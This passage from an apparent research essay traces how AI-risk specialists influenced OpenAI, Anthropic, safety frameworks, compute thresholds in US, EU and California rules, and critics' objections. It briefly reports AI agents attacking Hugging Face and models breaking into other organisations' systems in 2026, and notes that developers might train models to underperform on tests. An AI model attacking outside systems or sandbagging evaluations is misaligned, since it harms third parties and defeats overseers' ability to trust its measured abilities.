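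Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) explained that staff expected most of the grant's benefit to come from a partnership with OpenAI, and less from the money. Holden Karnofsky, who ran the foundation, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other member. He planned to visit about once a week and push for alignment research and analysis of future policy problems. The staff reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any group working only on reducing risk.

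Amodei and Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, were technical advisers to the foundation and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The foundation disclosed these relationships. Daniela Amodei later co-founded Anthropic.

Critics in the specialists' own community argue that the grant helped OpenAI succeed and so sped up AI in general. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funded the grant, and others reply that OpenAI would have raised money a little sooner or from somebody else. The grant was 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had pledged, but it may have been a larger share of the money OpenAI actually had.

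If OpenAI could easily have replaced the money, its offer of a board seat needs another explanation. Hoffman's was that OpenAI gained an endorsement from a foundation known for worrying about AI. The endorsement may have encouraged talented people with the same worries to join the company, and their work could have affected OpenAI's speed or caution much more than $10 million a year did.

Evidence that the board seat changed OpenAI's decisions is hard to find. OpenAI first stressed that everyone should have access to AI, while Open Philanthropy thought developers might need to keep some breakthroughs secure. By March 2017 Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement, but OpenAI's position had shifted before Karnofsky joined the board. The foundation planned to ask at each review whether the partnership had led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities". This was the right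 test, but outsiders cannot apply it without knowing what the board discussed.

### The promise to stop competing

A year after the grant, OpenAI published a charter with an unusual commitment to stop competing with, and start helping, a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. OpenAI would work out the details in case-by-case agreements, but the charter described a typical trigger as a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

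In the 2013 race model, a rival that would be as happy for the leader to win as to win itself has no reason to overtake, so even a leader with a tiny lead can take full safety precautions. OpenAI in effect promised to be that kind of rival. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom had also urged rival projects to collaborate and to share any enormous profits. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* mentioned the promise alongside a limit on shareholders' returns, which the company said would reduce the temptation to deploy something catastrophic for profit.

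These parallels are close, and the people involved knew one another. But the charter cites no sources, and OpenAI attributed it only to two years of work and to comments from people inside and outside the company. Nobody has published a draft that shows whether the promise came from Bostrom, Karnofsky or OpenAI's own staff.

The charter's promise to step aside applied only to safety-conscious rivals, and OpenAI itself would judge which rivals qualified. The promise did not cover careless rivals, which are the most dangerous to race against. The charter also committed OpenAI to staying at "the cutting edge of AI capabilities", on the grounds that advocacy alone would not be enough. Employees could therefore cite the charter to support either stepping aside or pushing ahead.

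*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April 2026, sets out a new list that does not mention stepping aside. Desmarais (2026) pointed out the omission in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*. Altman expected only that OpenAI would at times have to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious problems before going further. The charter containing the promise to step aside was still on OpenAI's website that June, so the company had not openly withdrawn the promise. OpenAI had already dropped "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit company, according to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026).

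### GPT-2 in stages

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several plausible paragraphs on almost any subject. OpenAI feared people would use the model to produce deceptive text in bulk, so at first it published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It released larger versions in May and August, then the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November, after watching for misuse at each step.

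The link to earlier writing is clearer for the GPT-2 release than for the charter. A year before the release, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* had raised the question of whether researchers should assess the risks of some results before publishing them. Brundage, its first author, was working at OpenAI by the time GPT-2 was released, and Amodei was an author of both the report and the GPT-2 paper. OpenAI had also predicted in its charter that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less.

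Altman now calls the concern about GPT-2 "a misplaced worry", but credits it with leading OpenAI to "iterative deployment", by which he means releasing each new level of AI so that society can get used to it before the next one arrives. Brundage and colleagues had asked in the misuse report when researchers should hold something back. OpenAI instead came away with a reason to keep releasing its work, which a company with products to sell would find easier to accept.

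GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, which probably made later warnings easier to dismiss. That does not mean the caution was a mistake, since nobody knew beforehand how people would use the model.

### Safeguards tied to measured abilities

Companies later wrote rules for models that did not exist yet. Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three use "if-then" commitments. If tests show that a model has a certain dangerous ability, the company must have certain safeguards in place before it goes further. For example, a company might commit to strengthening its protections against misuse and theft before releasing a model that can substantially help a novice make a biological weapon.

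People who disagree about the future can accept a rule like this. For example, an engineer who thinks dangerous models are 30 years away expects it to impose no burden until then. The rule also sets a trigger for action, which Richard Posner's advice to wait lacked. It specifies the warning signs in advance, whereas Grant Wilson's proposed treaty would have left experts to identify them.

No document shows that the companies took the idea from Posner or Wilson, but the links through people are much better documented. Berger and Oehlsen list METR, an organisation that tests AI models, among the developers of the if-then structure, along with the three companies, a British government department and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They also say Open Philanthropy funded some policy work of this kind. METR grew out of Christiano's research centre. At DeepMind, Dafoe's team tested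 models for dangerous abilities, and he says this work led to the Frontier Safety Framework.

In February 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic said their models were approaching the thresholds they had set in these commitments for help with biological weapons. But a company that writes its own thresholds and runs its own tests can revise both, and it has the strongest reason to do so when a new model is about to cross a threshold and a rival is close. Some governments later made such policies compulsory, which partly addresses this problem.

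### The pacing proposals of 2026

By September 2026 Amodei thought that safeguards alone were not enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that developers should make their models more capable at a slower rate, because AI had begun to speed up AI research drastically that summer and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, an AI company unrelated to their task. He proposed that every leading company let outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's. He also proposed that companies and governments in democracies agree on common standards and limits, and that those governments then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

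Campaigners called for a pause in 2023. Amodei thinks a pause then made little sense, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous AI. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His argument is reasonable for laboratory research but weaker for laws and treaties, which take years to negotiate and do not require a dangerous model to study.

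On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining would start in January, or later if the company was not satisfied with its progress on safety. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he called six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow. As an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new leading model to make later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that makes all leading developers wait 60 to 90 days, with an exception for safety work.

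Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated what these measures would achieve, using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project:

| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days before dangerous abilities arrive |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks before AI fully automates AI research |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months before AI fully automates AI research |

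The six weeks shrink to days because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the first figure is slightly too low, and all the figures are very uncertain. But the comparison suggests that the less-noticed measure mattered more than the one in the headlines.

Outsiders also have to take the delay largely on trust. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. The article also gives some evidence that the delay was real. Anthropic had already disclosed it to investors in October, in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk. Investors do not seem to have seen the delay as much of a sacrifice. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, but index funds were buying them that day, so it is unclear how much of the rise had to do with Amodei.

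In November, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. At the first limit, the main question would be whether people could still monitor what the model was doing. They said that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other companies were being as careful.

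They suggested setting the limits partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives each correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, and if it improves to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4. Perplexity is useful because it is a single number that companies already track, but someone would still have to decide which number corresponds to a given advantage over people.

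Much of this had appeared in earlier existential-risk research. Shulman and Armstrong had warned by 2011 that a lead of a few months could become overwhelming once machines did the research, and Amodei's waiting period is aimed at that stage. They had also expected that a treaty would need inspectors to monitor scientists as well as machines. Amodei exempts safety work from the wait, which follows Bostrom's 2002 principle that people should slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Altman and Brockman, who are competitors in the race themselves, complain about unknown rivals, which is the problem described in the 2013 race model.

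Other parts of the proposals are new. The early authors had nobody to inspect, while Anthropic has started to let evaluators in. Amodei's proposal specifies a number of days. Altman and Brockman also want limits even if researchers learn to build perfectly aligned AI, because we might still be unable to control something far beyond our understanding. MIRI's early work had assumed that a good enough design would solve the problem. Each company wants all of them to slow down together, but neither offers to stop for the other, as OpenAI's charter does.

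### More careful companies, or more companies in the race

The specialists disagree about whether they should have helped start these companies. Campos and Schiff report that one side thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are much more concerned about risk than competitors such as Meta. The other side thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are mainly to blame for speeding up AI, and doubts that their safety research makes up for it.

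Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but argues that Anthropic makes up for this through what he calls a Race to the Top, in which its good practices pressure other companies to match them. When new recruits chose Anthropic for a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. This is plausible, because skilled AI researchers are scarce. Belfield argued in 2020 that scarcity gave them unusual power over their employers, and quoted Hassabis advising them to "vote with their feet".

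However, Amodei concedes in a footnote that the strategy also partly works for a company that is not in the lead. If so, Anthropic could have stayed a little behind, set much the same example and sped up its rivals less. To justify leading, he would have to show that the extra influence was worth the extra speed. He points to Anthropic's record, including occasions when it gave up revenue or part of its lead, but readers cannot see what rivals would have done without Anthropic.

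It is also hard to tell whether the specialists' ideas or outside events made companies careful. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists incidents, disclosed between July and September 2026, in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into other organisations' systems. Any company might have slowed down after that, regardless of its founders' beliefs. Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model from February to June of that year is better evidence of earlier conviction, because it came before those disclosures. Amodei later said the company had probably lost a significant part of its lead as a result, though this is his own estimate.

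There is now better evidence that the specialists helped start the companies than that they affected how carefully the companies behave. The two readings are also compatible, since a company can be more careful than its rivals and still make all of them go faster.

Records from inside the companies could narrow the disagreement. OpenAI's fundraising correspondence from 2016 and 2017 might show whether another donor was ready to replace Open Philanthropy, and its board minutes might show whether Karnofsky changed any decision. Google's plans from before ChatGPT would help show how much OpenAI sped up the race. If Google was about to release a comparable chatbot anyway, OpenAI may have brought the race forward by only a few months.

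Researchers could test the effect on caution by comparing companies with strong and weak ties to the specialists. They could look at how long each company tests a finished model before release, how much computing power it devotes to safety, and how often it holds a model back. The years before the laws and incidents of 2026 would be the most useful to study, because a company that slowed down then was more likely to be doing so by choice.

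## How the ideas entered governments

Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, governments mostly treated AI as a matter for research budgets and industrial policy. Donald Trump signed the first American executive order on AI in February 2019. Michael Kratsios, who later directed the White House science office, recalls in CSIS's *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* that the order's main aim was leadership in research, at a time when few people associated AI with chatbots. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, dealt with uses of AI such as hiring and policing and set no duties for developers of general-purpose models.

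Ministers and voters could try ChatGPT for themselves. Campos and Schiff describe how students then used chatbots to cheat, organisations banned the tools over leaks and false information, and a *New York Times* journalist reported that a chatbot had tried to persuade him to leave his wife. These events made it easier to believe that AI might do things its makers had not intended, though none of them threatened anyone's survival.

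The specialists could offer trained people, some of whom had already worked in government, and several years of research on chips, arms control and the race between developers. They had no finished bill, but their most developed proposal was to regulate AI by the computing power used to train it.

### The letters and the summit of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree. The signatories included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on deep learning.

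Senators discussed the letter at a hearing that April. Mike Rounds, a Republican, said the greater risk was "taking a pause while our competitors leap ahead of us", TechTarget reported. Jason Matheny, by then president of RAND, did not defend the letter either, because he thought a verifiable international pause would be very difficult to negotiate, according to Defense Daily. Matheny had close ties to the specialists' main funder, so the letter divided people who shared many worries. No government imposed the moratorium.

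Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the Turing Award with Bengio, left Google in May, citing his growing concern about AI's risks. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement contained no policy demands, so executives could sign it and continue training larger models. This helps explain why so many more company leaders signed it than signed the pause letter.

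The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had met the heads of the same three companies six days before the statement. In June he announced a summit on AI safety, which took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to keep meeting and to support research, but accepted no limits on development. The summit also led to an international scientific report on AI safety, chaired by Bengio.

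Britain used the occasion to announce its AI Safety Institute, which grew out of a taskforce started that spring with £100 million. The institute tests models before release, but only if their developers agree, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out. The United States announced its own institute the same week, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In April 2024 it put Paul Christiano, who had led safety work at OpenAI, in charge of AI safety. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* attacked the specialists' role there and reproduced a post saying Christiano saw a 50% chance of "doom" once machines reached human-level intelligence.

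The British and American AI safety institutes are the clearest case of the specialists joining government themselves. Both have since dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June.

### How officials came to count operations

Training a modern AI system takes an enormous number of additions and multiplications, called floating-point operations. A compute threshold is a number of these operations above which legal duties apply to a model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵. A developer can calculate the number before training starts. Reaching a high threshold costs tens of millions of dollars or more, so it does not affect students and small firms.

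Hardware is also easier to control than knowledge, because a supplier can refuse to sell a chip but anybody can copy a program. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that large training runs are hard to hide because they need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. A few companies also dominate several steps in making the chips, so a government can influence a whole industry by regulating a small part of it.

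These arguments were several years old by then. Gwern Branwen had noticed the importance of chip factories before 2013. Sastry and colleagues name Tim Hwang as among the first to explain, in 2018, what computing power meant for governing AI. Hwang was then running the Harvard and MIT initiative on AI ethics and governance, outside the existential-risk community. The same year, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* raised the question of whether governments could monitor hardware, and Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI published measurements of how fast training runs were growing.

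CSET, the Georgetown think tank that Open Philanthropy had launched, then studied AI chips. In 2020, Saif Khan and Alexander Mann explained how these chips differ from ordinary ones and why they matter for national security. Ben Buchanan, also at CSET, described AI as a "triad" of data, algorithms and computing power. When the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, officials could draw on this work, and Matheny had recently left the White House. CSET therefore probably influenced those controls. But their purpose was to slow China's military, which an official could support without considering superintelligence.

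### From Senate testimony to the executive order

At a hearing in April 2023, Matheny doubted that a pause could work. He proposed instead that the government use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and models (Matheny, 2023, *Artificial Intelligence*). He suggested a threshold of 10²⁷ "bit operations" for training runs.

Matheny's figure of 10²⁷ looks ten times higher than the threshold the United States later adopted, but the difference may come mostly from the units. The 2022 chip controls weighted each operation by the bit length of the numbers it handled. If Matheny counted the same way, 10²⁷ bit operations on 16-bit numbers would be about 6 × 10²⁵ ordinary operations.

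Companies took up the idea in May. OpenAI suggested a "capability (or resources like compute) threshold" as a starting point for governing superintelligence, and Microsoft wrote that a compute threshold might be "the best option on offer today". In July Markus Anderljung of GovAI and his co-authors listed computing power as one way to define the "frontier" models a regulator should watch. Gillian Hadfield and colleagues proposed a national registry for models slightly larger than GPT-4.

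In October 2023, Egan and Heim proposed in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that companies renting out computing power should check who their largest customers are, much as banks do. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil wanted a moratorium on models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, which would have covered models already on sale. There was wide agreement that rules should be based on the amount of computing power used, but very little on where to set the threshold.

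Jeff Alstott of RAND made the proposal closest to the eventual American rule. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) asked a Senate subcommittee on 19 September for security rules covering models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which he called "several times larger than any AI system made before". He also wanted the government to know about clusters of more than 10,000 advanced chips, and wanted companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. He proposed that independent assessors examine leading models before, during and after training, with the power to hold back an unsafe one.

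President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October, six weeks after Alstott spoke. The order used the Defense Production Act, as Matheny had suggested. It required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to tell the Commerce Department about their plans, their safety tests and their protections against theft. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. The order also covered clusters able to perform 10²⁰ operations a second, which could reach 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days. It directed agencies to develop screening for synthetic DNA, but it did not give anyone the power Alstott had described to hold a model back.

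RAND's role is unusually well documented. According to a hostile letter to Matheny from the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), he acknowledged days before Biden signed the order that RAND had helped the White House draft it. A RAND spokesperson later described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions. According to Best of AI's summary, *Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role*, Politico obtained a recording of an internal RAND meeting and reported that RAND staff were involved in drafting the reporting requirements.

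Buchanan had by then moved from Georgetown to the White House. He responded to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* by saying that he had followed all ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. Both could be true even if he took good ideas from RAND. Officials routinely ask outside experts for drafts, and the controversy was mostly about who had paid these experts.

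Nobody has published evidence of who chose 10²⁶ as the threshold. Alstott's testimony makes RAND the most likely source, but the number is also the first power of ten above GPT-4's training compute, so anyone who wanted a round number that exempted every existing model could have chosen it independently. The public can request Biden's presidential records from January 2030, and those may show who chose it.

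### Europe chooses a lower threshold

European Union negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, and it became law the following year. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the model's risks, test it, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can change the threshold and apply the same duties to a model below it that proves equally capable.

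Pistillo and colleagues think an earlier draft may have set the threshold above 10²⁶. The lower figure brought GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra under the rules immediately, while the American order did not apply to any model publicly known at the time.

The evidence of specialist influence is weaker here than in Washington. In September 2023 Nicolas Moës and Frank Ryan of The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, proposed tiers of duties based on computing power, starting at 10²¹ operations, with a possible ban above 10²⁶. Their work probably made a tiered rule more familiar in Brussels, but none of their thresholds was the Act's 10²⁵. That threshold was a late addition, and much of the rest of the Act came from other people. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) credits scholars of bias, surveillance and exploitative work with informing the Act, and describes its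 focus as present harms.

### California's two attempts

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047. Special​ist influence on the bill is easy to establish, because the political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it and the Future of Life Institute campaigned for it. The bill originally set a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, and amendments limited it to models that also cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, pay for outside audits and be able to shut their models down. The state could have sued a developer whose carelessness led to a catastrophe.

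The bill also had to cover modified models, because someone can train a finished model further for much less money than it took to build. The final version treated the result as a new model if the extra training took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. If the training fell below either threshold, the original developer kept some responsibility for what other people did with the model, which alarmed companies that publish their models for anyone to download.

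Meta, Google, OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Ben Horowitz, the firm's co-founder, asked what would happen if 10²⁶ operations turned out to be "the size of the model you need to, like, cure cancer", according to ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* Anthropic said after the amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He criticised the threshold in his veto message, writing that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous and that a law covering only the largest could give the public a false sense of security.

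Newsom then asked a group of researchers to advise him. When the group published a draft, the Institute for Law & AI, where several of the threshold's advocates work, defended numerical thresholds. It conceded that nothing changes suddenly when a model crosses a threshold, but pointed out that the same is true in other areas of law and that thresholds help keep rules narrow.

A year to the day after the veto, Newsom signed a second Wiener bill, SB 53. It kept the 10²⁶ threshold but dropped the compulsory audits, the shutdown requirement and the new liability for catastrophes. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety policy and follow it. The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who warn about catastrophic risks. Berger and Oehlsen list SB 53 among the proposals Open Philanthropy considered valuable,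 some of which it had funded. The leading companies already had safety policies, so the law mostly made existing practice compulsory.

| Date | Proposal or law | Operations | What happens above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Matheny | 10²⁷ bit operations | Report to the government |
| September 2023 | Alstott | 10²⁶ | Security rules and independent assessment |
| October 2023 | US executive order | 10²⁶ | Report plans, tests and security |
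| October 2023 | Miotti and Wasil | 10²⁴ | Moratorium |
| December 2023 | EU AI Act, as agreed | 10²⁵ | Assess risks, test, report incidents |
| September 2024 | SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10²⁶ and $100 million | Safety plan, audits, shutdown, liability |
| September 2025 | SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish a safety policy, report incidents |

### Whether the number measures danger

Others shared Newsom's objection. Sara Hooker, who led the research division of the AI company Cohere, found "no clear scientific support" for using computing power to measure risk. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) called the 10²⁶ threshold arbitrary and argued that models below it could already help with harmful activities. Wiener replied that the threshold was meant to exempt those models, since tests had shown that existing models could not cause critical harm.

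The critics' case has grown stronger over time. Pistillo and colleagues cite research finding that improvements in language model algorithms are equivalent to doubling the computing budget every nine months. If that rate held from October 2023 to December 2026, developers would need about 19 times less computing power for the same result. A model that once took 10²⁶ operations would now take about 5 × 10²⁴, below both the European and American thresholds. Extra training and better prompting after the main run can add as much ability as a further 5-fold to 30-fold increase in computing power.

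The largest training runs have kept growing, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models, some of them harmless. Regulators also depend on developers to report honestly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that neither the EU nor the United States had an independent technical way to check their figures.

Pistillo and colleagues accept much of this and defend the threshold only as a filter for choosing which models deserve a closer look. Testing a model's abilities directly would measure danger better, but nobody can test a model before it exists, and tests can miss abilities that appear only when someone prompts the model in the right way. A developer might also train a model to do badly on a known test. A count of operations is a crude measure, but it lets a company planning a training run know in advance whether the law will apply.

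Specialists have never agreed on a compute threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which specify a level above which training would be illegal. Those levels differ by a factor of a thousand, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Miotti wanted a moratorium at 10²⁴ in 2023, but the paper lists him as proposing a ban at 10²⁷ and regulation from 10²⁵.

### Washington changes course twice

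Opponents were organising in Washington before SB 1047 reached Newsom. The forum post *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* quotes at length a Politico article describing a campaign led by IBM and Meta that also included Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said in 2023 that advanced AI "freaked" him out. A year later, as co-chair of the House task force on AI, he wanted to know exactly which threat or harm a new law would prevent. The specialists found this hard to answer because the catastrophes they feared had not happened.

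Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule only the previous September and had not finished it. At a summit in Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. But the Senate did not side with the industry in July, when it voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court.

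Both sides also began to spend heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a group of political committees, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million pledged by Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. One of its main targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written a state law on AI safety and was running for Congress. *The Influence Machine* reports, from election filings, that its subsidiary Think Big spent more than $4.4 million against him. The advertisements attacked his past work for the software company Palantir and barely mentioned AI. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

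The administration changed course again in 2026 because Mythos, the model Anthropic held back until June, could find security flaws in software extremely quickly. *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched it by May. The White House was considering an order on testing new models, only two months after the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted Anthropic as a supply chain risk. According to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026), technology billionaires persuaded Trump to delay the order, though much of his political base favoured regulation.

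Trump signed an order in June that asks companies to give the government access to new frontier models for up to 30 days before a wider release, so that officials can look for cybersecurity threats (Atlantic Council, *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*). Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) called this a notable departure for an administration that had resisted regulation. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, said Congress now had to "address catastrophic risk without ceding ground to China" (*Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*). The order is voluntary, whereas SB 53 and the EU's Act impose legal duties.

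Campaigners have since turned to the courts. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop them from developing more advanced models (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*). The suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

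A statement like the one of May 2023 did its signatories no harm when they made it, but a plaintiff can now use it to argue that they knew of the danger. The companies can reply that warning about a risk is not an admission of creating it unlawfully. Whatever the court decides, lawyers may advise other executives to say less about the risks in public.

### Other explanations for the shift

Visible progress in AI best explains when governments acted. The specialists had been making much the same case since 2014, and Britain and the United States acted within a year of ChatGPT's release. In 2026 Mythos had a similar effect on an administration that had no obligation to the specialists. But AI also improved quickly in 2025, while the US government was removing rules, so progress alone does not lead to regulation. Officials also cannot tell from it what a rule should contain.

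Rivalry with China explains the chip controls and much of the hostility to a pause. It also helped some safety measures, since Matheny and Alstott both argued that better security would stop foreign powers from stealing American models. In January 2025 Fortune (2025) quoted a White House adviser who wanted data centres on American soil to keep powerful systems from adversaries. Both administrations feared China, yet the second abolished the reporting duties that the first had introduced. The rivalry therefore explains how people argued for AI policy better than it explains which side won.

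The companies' lobbying had its greatest effect on how strict the rules were. OpenAI and Microsoft supported a compute threshold five months before Biden's order, and the order exempted every model they were then selling. But the threshold would reach the biggest developers first, and some of the same companies later fought SB 1047, so the accusation in the Senate letter to Matheny, that the order protected established companies, is a weak explanation for the threshold. Lobbying better explains why governments left out measures such as licences and audits, and why Trump's order was delayed in May 2026.

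The warnings of senior scientists probably did most to make extinction a respectable subject for ministers. Hinton and Bengio had helped invent the methods behind modern AI, so they were hard to dismiss as outsiders. Their influence is hard to separate from the specialists', because the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety organised the public statements that brought these warnings to their largest audience. Without Hinton and Bengio, the statement on extinction would have looked like the opinion of a small movement and of executives with a commercial interest in AI.

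The specialists' contribution is clearest in the details of the rules. ChatGPT was something like Goertzel and Pitt's "AGI Sputnik", and an official who had to draft rules quickly in 2023 could take the legal authority from Matheny's testimony and the threshold from Alstott's. The specialists had much less success building the political support needed to keep the American rule in force, and Biden's order lasted less than fifteen months.

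## Whether attention to extinction displaced attention to present harms

The warnings of 2023 put extinction in front of ministers and angered many people who worked on harms that AI was already causing. That June the journal *Nature* published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to it, quotes the editors' view that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The critics' objection combines three claims:

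- Talk of extinction makes the public less concerned about present harms, such as discrimination, surveillance and unsafe products.
- It takes lawmakers' time, research effort and money away from those harms.
- It serves the companies that build AI.

Each claim needs its own evidence. Voters could worry about both kinds of harm while their parliament deals with only one, and companies could benefit from talk of extinction even if it harmed nobody else.

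### The critics' case

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) after leaving Google, and the philosopher Émile Torres made the broadest version of the charge in 2024. They use the acronym TESCREAL for a group of beliefs that includes transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they argue that the drive to build AGI is rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition, and that many of the same discriminatory attitudes survive in the movement to build it. In their view, the systems this movement produces harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while the people building them use the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

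Gebru and Torres's best argument, which does not depend on this history, is that researchers should build systems for defined tasks, because people can develop safety procedures for a tool with a known purpose. For example, a hospital can check whether a program that reads X-rays misses more tumours in some patients than in others, but nobody can write a complete list of checks for a machine meant to do everything. If they are right, building AGI is a mistake that anyone who offers to make it safe has already accepted.

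The history is weaker evidence about what people want today. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the “TESCREAL” label is informative. The label groups MIRI, which wants AI development to stop, with people racing to build AGI.

AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated decisions, makes a narrower case in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. Müller and Spielkamp accept that AI has long-term risks and that future people matter, but object to how longtermists set priorities. They complain that once all future generations count, even a 1% chance of extinction outweighs any violation of living people's rights. The 1% is also a personal judgement, because we can't check the odds of extinction by repeated trials, as we can with a coin toss.

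Müller and Spielkamp suspect that such calculations favour dangers with short, easily modelled causal chains, such as a misaligned machine. They describe a longer route to disaster, in which human rights violations erode democracy until countries can no longer cooperate against any threat. They think this route is about as plausible but gets far less attention from longtermists, though they concede that someone would need to study how common the bias is. They also object to treating AGI as inevitable, because an official who believes it is coming will ask how to align it and may never ask what kinds of AI people want or who should build them.

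Critics are right that the probabilities of extinction are guesses. But the case for putting extinction first does not depend on counting trillions of future people, since even a small chance of killing everyone now alive would be a strong reason to act. Whether putting one problem first reduces the attention others get depends on where the extra attention comes from.

### Harms that fit neither label

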